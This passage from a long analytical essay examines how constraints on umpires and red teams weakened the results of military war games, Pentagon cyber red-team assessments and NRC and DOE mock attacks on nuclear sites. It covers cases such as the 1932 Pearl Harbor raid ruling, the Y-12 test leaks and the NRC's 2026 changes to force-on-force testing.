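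Thomas Fleming, in American Heritage's *Early Warning*, quotes the umpires' final verdict. They thought it "doubtful" that anyone could launch air attacks on Oahu "in the face of strong defensive aviation" without risking damage to the carriers and great losses among their aircraft. Fleming presents the verdict as battleship admirals refusing to see the obvious.

Yarnell's conclusions were closer to the umpires' than Fleming suggests. Although he had just raided Oahu himself, he wrote that an enemy would more likely base aircraft on the outlying islands and keep its carriers out of range. He thought it "hardly likely" that any nation would ever have enough carriers to justify risking them against shore defences when it had other means. He wanted more carriers, and Reilly writes that senior admirals also wanted larger carrier and air fleets afterwards, with more warships to protect them. The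 Army's lessons mostly concerned the landing, where horses had swum ashore and the artillery had taken more than seven hours to unload.

The umpires' verdict was reasonable as far as it went, but its weakness lies in the words about strong defensive aviation. On the first morning the defenders had almost nothing in the air, even though they were at war and expecting an attack. The carriers had reached their launching point, and their planes had arrived over the airfields at dawn. As with the blue staff's failure to foresee the first strike in 2002, people observed this directly, without needing a hit table, and it remained true however the umpires scored the bombs. The verdict obscured it by covering the whole week, including the raids that met real resistance.

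### The story of a cover-up

Later retellings presented the disagreement as suppression. Old Salt Blog's *When USS Lexington & USS Saratoga Attacked Pearl Harbor in 1932* says the pilots hit all the ships in the harbour with sacks of flour. It also quotes a Military.com article saying the umpires reversed their ruling under pressure from the War Department.

The 1932 documents support neither claim. Yarnell listed each squadron's targets, and none was a ship in the harbour. His strength table for the morning after the raid already includes the 26 losses, and he complained about the umpires at some length without mentioning a reversal.

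Fleming's version also has problems. He writes that the defenders persuaded the umpires to rule 45 planes hit by anti-aircraft fire, but Yarnell's table lists 26 lost to all causes. Some of the 45 may only have been damaged. Fleming also says the defenders argued that their battleships would have caught the carriers afterwards, but the Joint Board's plan gave the defenders no battleships.

There was some secrecy, most of it routine. Time reported that news would be held until the manoeuvres ended, because either side might benefit from it. In later games around Hawaii, according to Time's *Army & Navy*, the Navy Department had to clear the referees' findings before release. But a New York Times correspondent, quoted by Fleming, reported that the raid had caught the defenders "virtually napping". He wrongly added that they had still not found the fleet a day later; S-42 had attacked the *Saratoga*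 within two hours of the launch. Yarnell's report was confidential, but he sent it to the Naval War College, the Bureau of Aeronautics and every carrier squadron.

### Would a kinder ruling have changed anything?

The Navy had another chance to learn this lesson in 1938, when the *Saratoga* attacked Hawaii again during Fleet Problem XIX. MacDonald, in *Last of the Fleet Problems* (1962), writes that her planes photographed the beaches near Lahaina and bombed the fleet air base, two Army airfields and a radio station before returning to the ship. He puts the launch about 1,000 miles from Oahu, which is far beyond those aircraft's range and may be a misprint for 100. He does not report the umpires' score. Later, that year's manoeuvres included an unopposed carrier raid on naval bases near San Francisco, and the Navy's historian James Grimes wrote that the problem of defending a coast against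 such attacks "was seen to be one difficult of solution". In 1940 a joint air exercise showed that the Army and Navy needed to cooperate more closely in defending Hawaii.

By 1940 the Navy had plenty of evidence that carriers could reach and bomb Hawaii, but the Japanese attack of December 1941 still caught the island unready. A more generous ruling in 1932 seems unlikely to have changed that. The fleet did not move its base to Pearl Harbor until 1940, so in 1932 there was no anchored battle fleet to worry about. In addition, most of Yarnell's planes carried 116-pound bombs, which could wreck a hangar but not a battleship. In 1934, after another fleet problem, the fleet's commander-in-chief said that at least three-quarters of carrier planes should carry bombs of 500 or 1,000 pounds.

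The Japanese attack in 1941 suggests that the umpires may have set Yarnell's aircraft losses too high. The Japanese lost 29 of about 350 planes over Oahu, or 8%, while the umpires ruled that Yarnell had lost 19% of his. But the Americans in 1941 were at peace until the bombing began, while the defenders in the 1932 exercise were already at war, so a higher rate was a fair guess.

A more pessimistic finding does not necessarily produce a better defence. By 1941 the U.S. Navy had learned from exercises that its ships' anti-aircraft fire was weak. According to a history published by the Navy, this was one of the main reasons the battleships were in port rather than at sea when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

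### The games before Midway

The most famous story of a biased umpire is about the Japanese navy's war games in May 1942, which rehearsed its plan to capture Midway, an American-held atoll northwest of Hawaii. The usual source is *Midway*, a book by the Japanese naval officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, published in English in 1955. In their telling, bombers from the atoll attacked the Japanese carriers in the game while the carriers' own planes were away. Okumiya, as umpire, threw dice and ruled that two carriers had sunk. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, reduced the number of hits, which saved one of them. The other reappeared in the next stage of the games. A month later the Americans sank four Japanese carriers in the real battle.

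The book is not fully reliable. In *Shattered Sword* (2005), Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully used Japanese records to show that Fuchida's account of the battle's decisive minutes was wrong. That does not disprove the story of the dice, and Okumiya was at least describing his own ruling. But Fuchida and Okumiya were both writing after a disastrous defeat, when a story about an arrogant superior had obvious appeal.

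Even if every detail is true, Ugaki's reduction was a defensible estimate of that attack. In the battle, aircraft from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly without scoring a hit. Dive-bombers from American carriers sank them. If the umpires had let the dice roll stand, they would have warned the Japanese about the wrong aircraft, although a commander who had seen two carriers sink in the game might have guarded more carefully against all aircraft.

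Bringing the sunken carrier back for the next stage is a separate matter. That stage rehearsed later operations in the South Pacific, and restoring a ship for it was no worse than refloating the American fleet in 2002. It became dangerous only if the planners forgot that, under their own umpires' ruling, they might have to fight that campaign without the carrier.

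## Limits of time, tools and permission on Pentagon cyber red teams

A cyber red team attacks real computers, so umpires can see whether it got in. The Pentagon's teams often get in. But they usually have only a week or two, few have the tools of a hostile state, and exercise controllers seldom let them do much damage once inside. When such a team fails, the network may be secure, or the team may have lacked the tools or time to succeed.

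### The Director's job

Most of the public evidence comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress wrote the Director's duties into law in 1983. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the purpose was to field weapons that work in combat "regardless of the competing acquisition priorities". The Director approves the test plans for major weapons and reports the results to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The Director doesn't work for the officials who build the weapons, who have schedules to keep and budgets to defend, whereas Joint Forces Command tested its own theory in 2002.

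Eligible Receiver 97 was a surprise test of Defense Department networks. A few years later, in fiscal 2003 (which began in October 2002), Congress told the office to also assess the military's working networks every year. The office relies on red teams that belong to the armed services and defence agencies, and the National Security Agency certifies them. Eight teams held that certification in fiscal 2019.

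DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2014 sets out a two-stage procedure for testing new weapons. In the first stage, testers look for flaws with the help of the weapon's programme manager, who then has a chance to fix them. In the second, a red team attacks the weapon while a military unit uses it to carry out a mission, to measure how well the unit copes.

The other setting is a large exercise run by a combatant command, a headquarters that directs American operations in a region or handles a function such as transport. The red team attacks the command's working network while the staff fight a simulated war. If the controllers allow it, the team can pass stolen plans to the opposing force.

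### Two weeks on the network

Most tests and exercises last one to two weeks, according to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2017. Some exercises last five days, barely long enough to confirm that staff can do their ordinary jobs. In that time the red team has to study the network, break in, find the important computers and avoid being noticed.

A real intruder can spread this work over months. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* chapter for fiscal 2021 gives the example of the SolarWinds attackers, who entered commercial networks, erased the signs of their presence and kept their access for months.

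Getting permission also takes time. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2015 reports that officials drafted separate ground rules for each event, network and team, which delayed weapons tests and the start of red-team work for exercises.

A short exercise can also end before defenders show what they are able to do. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2019 reports very few cases of recovery after an attack, partly because detecting an intruder and restoring a system often took longer than the exercise lasted.

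### Missing tools and departing experts

The office grades red teams by the attackers they can imitate, from novices to advanced states. In fiscal 2019, most teams worked at the moderate level or below, and none could routinely reach the top level. Several certified teams had lost so much skill that the office could no longer use them.

Pentagon cyber red teams kept losing skilled people. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2016 reports that seven years earlier the department had an "enviable share" of master-level operators. Many had since left for private companies that offered higher pay and an easier working life, while demand for red teams had more than doubled. Those who stayed went from one event to the next and had little time to learn new methods. The Army's Threat Systems Management Office alone took part in more than 200 events in fiscal 2018.

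Teams also found it hard to buy advanced tools through normal military purchasing. In one fiscal 2015 exercise, improved defences blocked a red team that was using publicly available methods. Intelligence analysts believed the enemy it was playing had better methods, so the office brought in tools from two specialist developers, and the team used them to get past the defences. Without those tools, the exercise would have recorded a successful defence against an enemy who could probably have broken through.

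Most teams had no experience with some kinds of attack. Aircraft, ships and vehicles pass commands between their parts over specialised data links that work differently from the internet. An attacker may also be able to send harmful data by radio. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal 2022 reports that relatively simple radio attacks had caused major disruption in the small number of events that included them. A red team that knows only ordinary computer networks would miss these weaknesses however much time it had.

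Intelligence agencies also classify much of what they know about foreign hackers so highly that the people planning a test can't make full use of it.

### Breaking in without breaking anything

In fiscal 2014, exercise authorities mostly let red teams enter networks and copy information, but not shut systems down. They usually also stopped the opposing force from using what the red team had stolen. Under that restriction, a fuel convoy would arrive safely even if the red team had stolen its route, and the staff would never find out how much harm a real enemy would have done by attacking it.

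The commands had understandable reasons for these limits. They told the office they feared that cyber attacks would distract from their other training goals or prevent them from being met. According to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2020, a large exercise costs between $8 million and $18 million. A commander who has spent that much to rehearse a deployment doesn't want the staff to spend the week unable to use their computers. Kernan faced much the same choice in 2002, when his paratroopers were waiting and his fleet had been sunk. Cyber attacks can also be unsafe because the networks carry real military business during the exercise. The office accepted that commanders should refuse an attack that could endanger people.

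The limits still affect the results. Because the red team stops after gaining access, the office has to estimate the damage that would have followed, much as the umpires did in 1932. In fiscal 2015 it judged in many cases that the stolen information could have led to "catastrophic kinetic impacts", meaning physical destruction. That may well be right, but the assessors observed only the break-in.

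The staff also miss the chance to practise working without their computers. In its fiscal 2021 chapter, DOT&E warned that this gives troops and their leaders "a false sense of confidence". It wanted every major exercise to include a period when staff must keep working during a realistic cyber attack. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered much the same in 2011, and two Secretaries of Defense had endorsed the order. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E still found that commanders seldom allowed realistic damage and prioritised other training goals.

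A cyber range, a separate network built for testing, avoids the conflict because a red team can wreck it without stopping any real work. In fiscal 2016 DOT&E thought ranges might be the only acceptable place for a full attack of the kind an advanced state could launch. By fiscal 2023 it was paying for a virtual copy of some older systems used to command nuclear forces, where red teams could try things that would be difficult on the originals. But a range's builders may leave out the forgotten connection or badly chosen password through which a real intruder would enter.

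### Clouds that the Pentagon could not test

The armed forces increasingly keep their data on computers owned by commercial cloud companies. In fiscal 2015 the office asked for contracts that would let the department test these services independently. Six years later the department was storing highly sensitive classified data in commercial clouds, but its contracts still didn't allow it to assess the companies' infrastructure. Red teams could attack the department's own software and accounts in the cloud, but not the companies' underlying systems.

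Several companies offered joint tests with their own red teams. DOT&E welcomed this as a first step but didn't consider it equivalent to independent testing. A company that helps test its own product has some influence over what the testers look at.

DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal 2023 reports that limited access had prevented the Pentagon from independently carrying out realistic tests of cloud companies' infrastructure, even though its main cloud contracts and a recent law required such tests by then.

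The cloud restriction left red teams with no results for a part of the system on which everything else depended. A command could therefore do well in an exercise even though nobody had tested the computers that held its data. This is worse than using a weak red team, whose results readers can at least discount.

### Ten years of annual reports

In fiscal 2014, red teams imitating beginner and intermediate attackers showed that many military missions were at risk. Nearly every weapon programme tested that year had significant flaws, and testers could have found nearly all the flaws with novice or intermediate techniques. Commands met more than 85% of the relevant security standards, but this gave them little protection, because a single weak password could let an attacker reach the rest of a network. In a rare success, the US Transportation Command quickly detected an intermediate-level attack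 and stopped it during an exercise called Turbo Challenge.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined weapons tests from 2012 to 2017 in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). It found that testers had discovered serious flaws in nearly all the weapons under development. One two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Some programme officials dismissed such results as unrealistic. The office thought the weapons were probably more vulnerable than the tests showed, because the tests had been limited in scope and sophistication.

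Defences had begun to improve by fiscal 2016, when some weapons and networks held out for the first time against red teams with limited abilities. But teams playing a moderate or weaker attacker still "routinely" got into military networks and worked there undetected for long periods. The limits on these teams make the finding more worrying, since an advanced state could presumably have done at least as well.

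In fiscal 2017, red teams found it harder to get into networks than three years earlier, and defenders caught them more often. The teams were much easier to catch when they had to bring in their own tools instead of using the administrators' tools already on the network. Defenders did best on small networks with at least one defender for every few hundred users. On very large networks, such as an Air Force network with about 800,000 users, red teams could still move easily without being detected.

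DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2018 reports a growing number of cases in which red teams struggled to break in or keep their access. The office called this encouraging and attributed it both to better defences and to the teams having too little time to prepare the full range of attacks that the enemy they were playing would have used. It did not estimate how much each contributed. It also judged that defences were not improving faster than attackers' abilities. A year later it described a "widening gap" between its red teams and hostile states, and most weapons tests that year used simulated attackers much weaker than an advanced enemy.

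In fiscal 2021 the office compared its red teams with what intelligence agencies had reported about advanced attackers. The most common gaps were too little time on the network, limited tools, weak tactics, unrealistic rules of engagement and failure to plan a coherent campaign from beginning to end.

The last gap matters because commands trust each other's networks. In fiscal 2018, one red team broke into a command, which allowed a second team playing the same enemy to attack another command. A test confined to either headquarters would have missed that route.

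The results kept improving after 2021. In fiscal 2022 red teams at two or more commands could not break in, or could not move around when the organisers gave them access. In fiscal 2023 the outer defences of most commands held up well. But red teams that got past those defences generally succeeded, and the office thought a patient enemy would very likely get past them eventually.

### When a weak red team starts to fail

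Red teams were clearly finding their work harder, partly because defences had improved. It is much less clear how far those improvements protected the networks from an advanced state attacker.

Suppose a network has eight weak points that a moderately skilled red team knows how to attack, and each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success. A team that tries all eight has a 94% chance of getting in. If the defenders then fix six of them, a team that tries both remaining weak points has a 51% chance. If a shorter exercise leaves time to try only one, the chance drops to 30%.

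Now suppose a hostile state can attack the same eight points and four others that the red team doesn't know about. Its chance of getting in is 99% before the repairs and 88% afterwards. The network has become much safer against moderate attackers, but the state will still usually get in, even though the red team's results suggest a large improvement.

The repairs help more than this example suggests. A state that can no longer use a stolen password may have to use tools that are easier to detect. Some defences also work against attackers of every skill level. Dividing a network into separate parts slows anyone who gets in, and a defender who notices an administrator's account copying thousands of files at night can respond without knowing how the intruder got the password. DOT&E's review of exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2020 found that red teams had difficulty disrupting missions on networks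 that were actively defended by well-trained people and that required fresh proof of identity for every data request, an approach called zero trust.

The fiscal 2022 tests in which red teams started inside the network and failed are more reassuring than a strong outer defence. Getting in is where a state's better tools would help it most, and the organisers had already given the red teams that access. But moving through a network unseen also takes skill, so those failures depended partly on how good the red team was.

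### Red teams that stay

The office dealt with the shortage of time mainly by letting red teams work all year. In 2013 it agreed with the US Pacific Command that one cyber assessment a year was no longer acceptable. The following year three commands approved standing ground rules that allowed a "persistent cyber opposing force" to operate on their networks without new permission for each event.

A persistent team quietly studies the network for months and collects ways in. When an exercise begins, it can give these to the red team playing the enemy, so the simulated war starts with an intruder already inside the network, as a real war might. When the persistent team finds a serious flaw, it tells the people who run the network, helps them fix it and later checks that the repair works, a process the office calls "find-fix-verify".

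According to DOT&E's fiscal 2016 chapter, the persistent teams found serious flaws that more than ten years of short exercises had missed. During the pandemic they kept working remotely while other testing slowed. When the department hurriedly introduced a new system for working from home, they found configuration mistakes that could have let an enemy into commands' unclassified networks and that an annual exercise would not have caught in time. The department's chief information officer then issued instructions for fixing the mistakes.

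Persistent teams had more time than teams in short exercises, but they also had standing permission and sometimes expert help, and the networks they examined had changed over the years. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of time, though time seems to account for much of the difference in results. In fiscal 2017 the office noted that teams with longer to plan and carry out their attacks often found more flaws and better understood what those flaws meant for military operations.

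A shortage of skilled people hindered expansion of the work more than a lack of money did. A typical assessment cost between $400,000 and $800,000, a small fraction of the cost of the exercise around it. In fiscal 2021 the office paid for persistent operations at six commands, but there were so few planners and operators that it described the work as more "part-time" than persistent.

The office then reorganised the teams around military missions instead of regions. In fiscal 2023 three red teams spent about six months on the networks of several headquarters before and during a combined exercise of the Pacific and transportation commands. They used real intelligence to choose specific targets. This addressed the lack of time and some of the planning problems, but the office still reported that red teams were short of staff and advanced tools.

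### Whether anyone fixed the flaws

A realistic test improves security only if somebody acts on the results. At one major command in fiscal 2018, senior leaders reported the red team's findings to their own superiors and made repairs a priority. Within 60 days, the command had fixed every flaw the assessors identified, and the assessors had checked the repairs.

The Government Accountability Office described a weapon for which officials had corrected only one of twenty flaws from an earlier assessment. In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general found that military organisations did not consistently fix the flaws red teams had reported or include them in a formal plan for doing so. Year after year the office found the same kinds of weakness, including badly protected passwords and software without the latest security updates.

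The Defense Department was slow to act on warnings about the Joint Regional Security Stacks, room-sized sets of equipment meant to protect the military's regional networks. The Army and Air Force began installing them in 2016 without an operational test, although earlier trials had shown that defenders could not use them effectively. In fiscal 2019 the department was still installing them, despite several assessments showing that they did not help against realistic attacks. A year later, red-team findings helped persuade officials to shut down the version on the department's secret network.

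In fiscal 2023 DOT&E reported that commands almost always did better in later assessments. But if the same red team returns with the same methods, part of that improvement may come from commands learning how that team works.

### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. The office published its next annual report in March 2026 under an acting director, Carroll Quade. By then the administration was calling the Defense Department the Department of War.

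The office also removed some programmes from its oversight list, merged others, and ended the fiscal year with 173 systems. Merging two entries changes little if the same people still examine both systems. Removing a programme matters more because the Director no longer approves its test plan, which gives the service that wants the weapon more freedom to decide how hard the test should be.

The March 2026 report shows that the old limits on testing remain. The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, about the same proportions as in the previous nine years. The limits it listed included safety restrictions and networks or subsystems that testers were not allowed to attack.

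In the report, the office also assessed whether 12 systems could survive attack. It rated six of them survivable, or 50%, compared with 30% over the previous nine years. Weaknesses to cyber attack were the main reason for the poorer ratings. Two more failures would have lowered the rate to 33%, and the office assesses different systems each year. The rise may reflect better security, an easier group of systems or weaker attacks.

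The office now wants to combine the manufacturer's tests, the developers' tests and its own, so that weapons reach the troops sooner. This could expose flaws while they are still cheap to fix. The office would also rely more on data from companies and programme offices with an interest in the result, so the Director's staff will need enough time and expertise to check that data.

*Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same report, says DOT&E plans to study how recent test and evaluation "workforce reductions" have affected expertise across the department. It also asks for more trained testers and red-team members, and for specialists in cloud systems, radio links and artificial intelligence.

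## Mock attacks on nuclear sites with a capped attacker and an announced date

In a mock attack on an American nuclear plant, the regulator caps the attackers' strength in advance, and the guards know roughly when the attack will come. Even so, the guards lost at a large share of plants in the 1990s. They seldom lose now, but in 2026 the regulator decided to give the plants much more control over the test.

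### From the threat description to the score

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, bases its mock attacks on the design basis threat, its official description of the strongest attacker that a plant must be able to defeat. The description covers the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics, and most of it is secret. The NRC issued the first version in 1977, added vehicle bombs in 1993 and revised it in April 2003. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), the commissioners called the new version the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face under existing law. The limit therefore depends partly on what a company's guards can do, and real attackers could exceed it. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long campaigned for stricter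 reactor security, points out in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that the NRC has never required plants to defend against attack by jets or drones.

Until 2026, NRC inspectors planned the attack during a week at the plant. They toured the site, tried out attacks on a model of it and chose the scenarios. The mock attackers worked out the details and rehearsed. About two weeks later, everyone returned for the mock attack. In between, the plant's own staff wrote the timetable of simulated events and the instructions for the controllers, according to an NRC background paper. They could also object to anything they thought was unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. A few employees therefore knew where the attack would come, and the test depended on them not telling the guards.

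The plant needs to know the date because its regular shift must keep protecting the reactor while a second team of guards fights the mock attackers. That second team arrives rested and expecting an assault. The exercise can therefore show whether alert guards reach their positions in time, but it reveals little about whether a bored guard would notice a cut fence at three in the morning.

Both sides fire blanks from weapons fitted with lasers, and sensors on their clothing register hits. Explosives are simulated too, so a controller has to decide how long a door would have held. Making the attackers wait too long gives the guards extra time to get into position, while letting them through too soon helps the attackers.

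The attackers win if they simulate destroying a complete "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, lists four possible results. An exercise is "effective" if the guards carry out their plan and protect the target set, "marginal" if the attackers destroy only part of it, and "ineffective" if the defence fails. It is "indeterminate" if a fault in the exercise makes the outcome impossible to judge. For example, an exercise can be rated indeterminate rather than effective because the guards stopped the attackers by a method that was not in their plan or training.

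### Extra guards and rubber guns

The NRC began these tests in 1991 and by 1998 had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. Lyman writes that the attackers managed to simulate a meltdown at 27 of the 57 (47%). GAO read the reports on all 80 evaluations held up to September 2001 and found that the guards had lost at least one exercise in 29 of them (36%). Subtracting the first count from the second leaves only two failures in the last 23 or so evaluations. The plants may have improved that much, or the two counts may rest on different definitions of failure.

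The plants had up to 12 months' notice. Many used it to train their guards for the test, put up fences or build new firing positions. An NRC official told GAO that in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, plants used more guards than their security plans required, 80% more on average. After the test, a plant could go back to the number in its plan, and the NRC could not object because it could hold the plant only to that plan.

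The reinforcements seem to have made a large difference. According to the evaluation reports, guards lost at least once at 10 of the 45 plants that had strengthened their defences (22%), and at 19 of the 35 that kept to their plans (54%). Plants that prepared hardest may have had better guards to begin with, so the extra preparation may not explain the whole gap. If the official's count is right, at least seven of the 35 plants in the second group also had extra guards, because at most 28 of the 80 evaluations took place without them.

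The attackers were off-duty guards, guards from other plants and managers. These guards had trained only to defend a plant, and some of the attackers had an interest in losing. Most participants carried rubber guns, and the controllers had to judge who had hit whom. In one exercise the controllers reported that they could not tell when anyone had fired.

The NRC also never used every capability that the design basis threat allowed. The official in charge told GAO that a full-strength attack would have succeeded too often, which might have ended the programme. The official therefore had a reason to avoid finding too many weaknesses, and the fear was realistic. Lyman writes that the industry, embarrassed by the results, pressed the NRC to stop the tests, and that the NRC did so in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the test team, objected, and the tests later resumed.

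The NRC replied that GAO had written a historical account that ignored improvements since September 2001. The NRC had dealt with one of the complaints earlier, in November 2000, when it barred plants from adding guards or barriers for a test. But it held only eight more evaluations before suspending the programme after the attacks of 11 September.

The failures are still informative because most of the constraints helped the guards. A plant that lost after a year's notice, with extra guards and against part-time attackers, would probably have lost to a trained group on an ordinary night. However, the off-duty guards who played the attackers knew the industry's defences better than most terrorists would, and a confused controller could wrongly rule a defender dead. These factors could explain some of the 29 failures, but probably not most. The 51 evaluations without a loss are much weaker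 evidence of good security, since nobody knows how many of those plants would have held with their normal guard force.

### The leaked scenarios at Y-12

The Department of Energy tests its own nuclear sites, and in 2003 its rules were stricter than the NRC's. It used attackers trained in offensive tactics, often went beyond the design basis threat and made sites keep any defences they had added for a test. The results were still misleading if the guards knew the attackers' plan.

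The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. A live test there cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site simulated most attacks on a computer and tested only selected ones with real guards. Before a test on 26 June 2003, the simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four scenarios. The guards won all four, which made the site manager suspicious.

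The manager asked the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General to investigate, and it published *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* in January 2004. The inspectors found that two of the guards taking part had watched computer simulations of all four scenarios the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others to do. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain early events would reveal which attack was under way. Other guards said that after the first scenario, word had also spread among the guards about the order of the remaining targets.

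The inspector general called the results "tainted" and unreliable. The guards may still have been better than the computer predicted. One reason for holding a live test was to find out, but the leak made that impossible.

The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described tampering that went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, what they were after and whether they would try a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly had this information, along with the exact number of attackers, three weeks ahead. Other accounts described a guard following the attackers on their preparatory tour, trucks parked where defenders could shoot from behind them, and managers replacing weaker guards with the best available. Managers also kept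 six or seven more armed guards on standby than usual. Some guards had removed the batteries from their laser sensors or covered the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline so that hits would not register.

This part of the case rests on testimony that the inspectors found credible but had no documents to support. Two employees of Wackenhut, the guard contractor, denied passing on secret information. They said the company trained its guards to defend the most vulnerable places, which the tests also concentrated on, so a guard might easily mistake good training for a leak. That could explain some of the accounts about targets, but not those about Vaseline. One of the two employees acknowledged that guards had tampered with their equipment years earlier, and said managers had taken action when they caught someone. Wackenhut had also admitted to using standby guards, and said it had since stopped.

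Wackenhut started work at Oak Ridge only in January 2000, so earlier contractors must have been responsible for many of the incidents. The inspectors still had reason for concern about the company, because its staff helped to plan the tests of its own guards and its fee depended partly on how well it protected the site.

### Three peace activists

On 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. They were unarmed, and the guards had no advance warning.

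The break-in exposed a weakness in noticing intruders and responding to them on an ordinary night, but it does not prove that the guards would have lost a gunfight. Even an honest victory in the 2003 exercise would have been little evidence that the guards could notice and respond to intruders on such a night.

The department ordered a full inspection of the site, which began on 27 August. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) explains that within days the inspectors discovered that guards had seen the answers to one of their tests. According to a news report on that review, *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the department had emailed the test to the company that ran Y-12. That company forwarded it to a manager at the guard contractor, and it then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who used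 it as a "training aid". The contractor's employees said they had not noticed its heading, "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". The inspector general doubted their denials but could not disprove them. The email had not told its recipients to keep the test secret, so they could have compromised it through carelessness rather than a plan to cheat.

### A guard company that supplied the attackers

While the NRC was redesigning its tests in 2004, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, hired Wackenhut to supply and manage a permanent team of mock attackers. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, complained to the NRC that Wackenhut guarded 30 of the country's 64 plant sites and called the arrangement a "blatant conflict of interest". Congressman Edward Markey compared it to "a take-home exam", as Time's *Are These Towers Safe?* reported.

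The industry answered that Wackenhut had the experience. Marvin Fertel, the institute's chief nuclear officer, said a former Army Ranger and two special operations veterans would develop the attacks. He added that when the team attacked a plant guarded by Wackenhut, it could not include that plant's guards, according to NEI Nuclear Notes (2005), the institute's blog. Richard Michau, who ran Wackenhut's nuclear division, told Time that it would be "pretty obvious" if the attackers were taking it easy. The NRC said its commissioners had considered the conflict before allowing the industry to use its own employees. They required Wackenhut to manage the attackers and the guards separately.

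These safeguards addressed some of the problem. Keeping a plant's own guards off the attacking team prevents people from going easy on their friends, but Wackenhut could still lose business if its attackers embarrassed its guards. Referees would probably notice an attacker who barely tried, but not one who chose a slightly worse route. Still, the new team was better than the managers and off-duty guards of the 1990s, and the arguments against it were based on what Wackenhut might do, not on evidence that it had deliberately lost an exercise.

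The industry still supplies the attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute manages one team, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage another. NRC inspectors and advisers from the military's Special Operations Command supervise both.

### The 2005 law and recent results

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to hold force-on-force exercises at least once every three years. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable", and the NRC must reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results. As safeguards, the NRC has relied on a mock attack team independent of the plant, standard laser equipment provided by the government, and scenarios written by its own inspectors.

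Of the 33 exercises in 2025, including those at one fuel factory, the NRC rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. It rated only eight exercises ineffective from 2018 to 2025, and never more than two in a year. The 2025 exercises were part of 18 inspections, so the guards lost in at most 11% of inspections that year, compared with the 36% GAO reported for the earlier programme.

Much of this improvement is probably real, because plants added guards and barriers after 2001 and the mock attackers are better trained and equipped than the ones who carried rubber guns. But the results apply only to attackers within the design basis threat, and the public cannot see how demanding the scenarios were. Failure also has mild consequences. The guards failed to protect the reactor in all eight ineffective exercises, yet these led to "green" findings, the NRC's category for problems of very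 low significance.

NRC staff wrote that the exercises continue to reveal weaknesses that are hard to find by reading a plant's security plan. That is a reason to hold more exercises, but the NRC cut the number it led at each plant from three per cycle to two, and then to one from January 2026. If a plant's guards would lose one realistic attack in five, three independent exercises would miss the weakness 51% of the time, two would miss it 64% of the time, and one would miss it 80% of the time.

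### Handing the test to the plants

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. That July the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to stop leading the exercises. In February 2026 an NRC staff paper, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, proposed a compromise in which the NRC would choose the targets, the direction of attack and the capabilities to test, and the plant would write the detailed scenario, which the NRC would have to approve.

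The staff also planned to adopt an industry-developed scoring system that would limit how many features of the design basis threat an exercise could combine. They argued that a scenario can become too complicated to simulate well, and that a private guard force should face the most probable attacks. They also planned to drop from the exercises some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow unguarded openings, and to assess them in other ways. Both changes could make the exercises more realistic, but a real attacker would look for the combination or opening that the guards had not practised against. The official who held back in the 1990s had also wanted to keep the tests acceptable to the industry.

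In April 2026, the commissioners approved most of the plan but rejected a staff proposal to return to two exercises per inspection, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They also went further than the staff had proposed by deciding that, after the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will stop running exercises and will observe a single one conducted by each plant.

Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the NRC's reactor office, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said plants know their buildings better than the NRC, so their involvement would add realism. The NRC will also drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which Groom thinks made both sides care too much about winning. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*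 (2026), Lyman compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and said they would violate the law's conflict-of-interest requirement.

Groom's argument makes sense for training, but the NRC also uses the exercises to measure whether a plant can defend itself. Without formal outcomes, the NRC will no longer be able to tell Congress in its annual report how often the guards lost. The staff paper itself warned that people might see the change as making plants less accountable for correcting their weaknesses.

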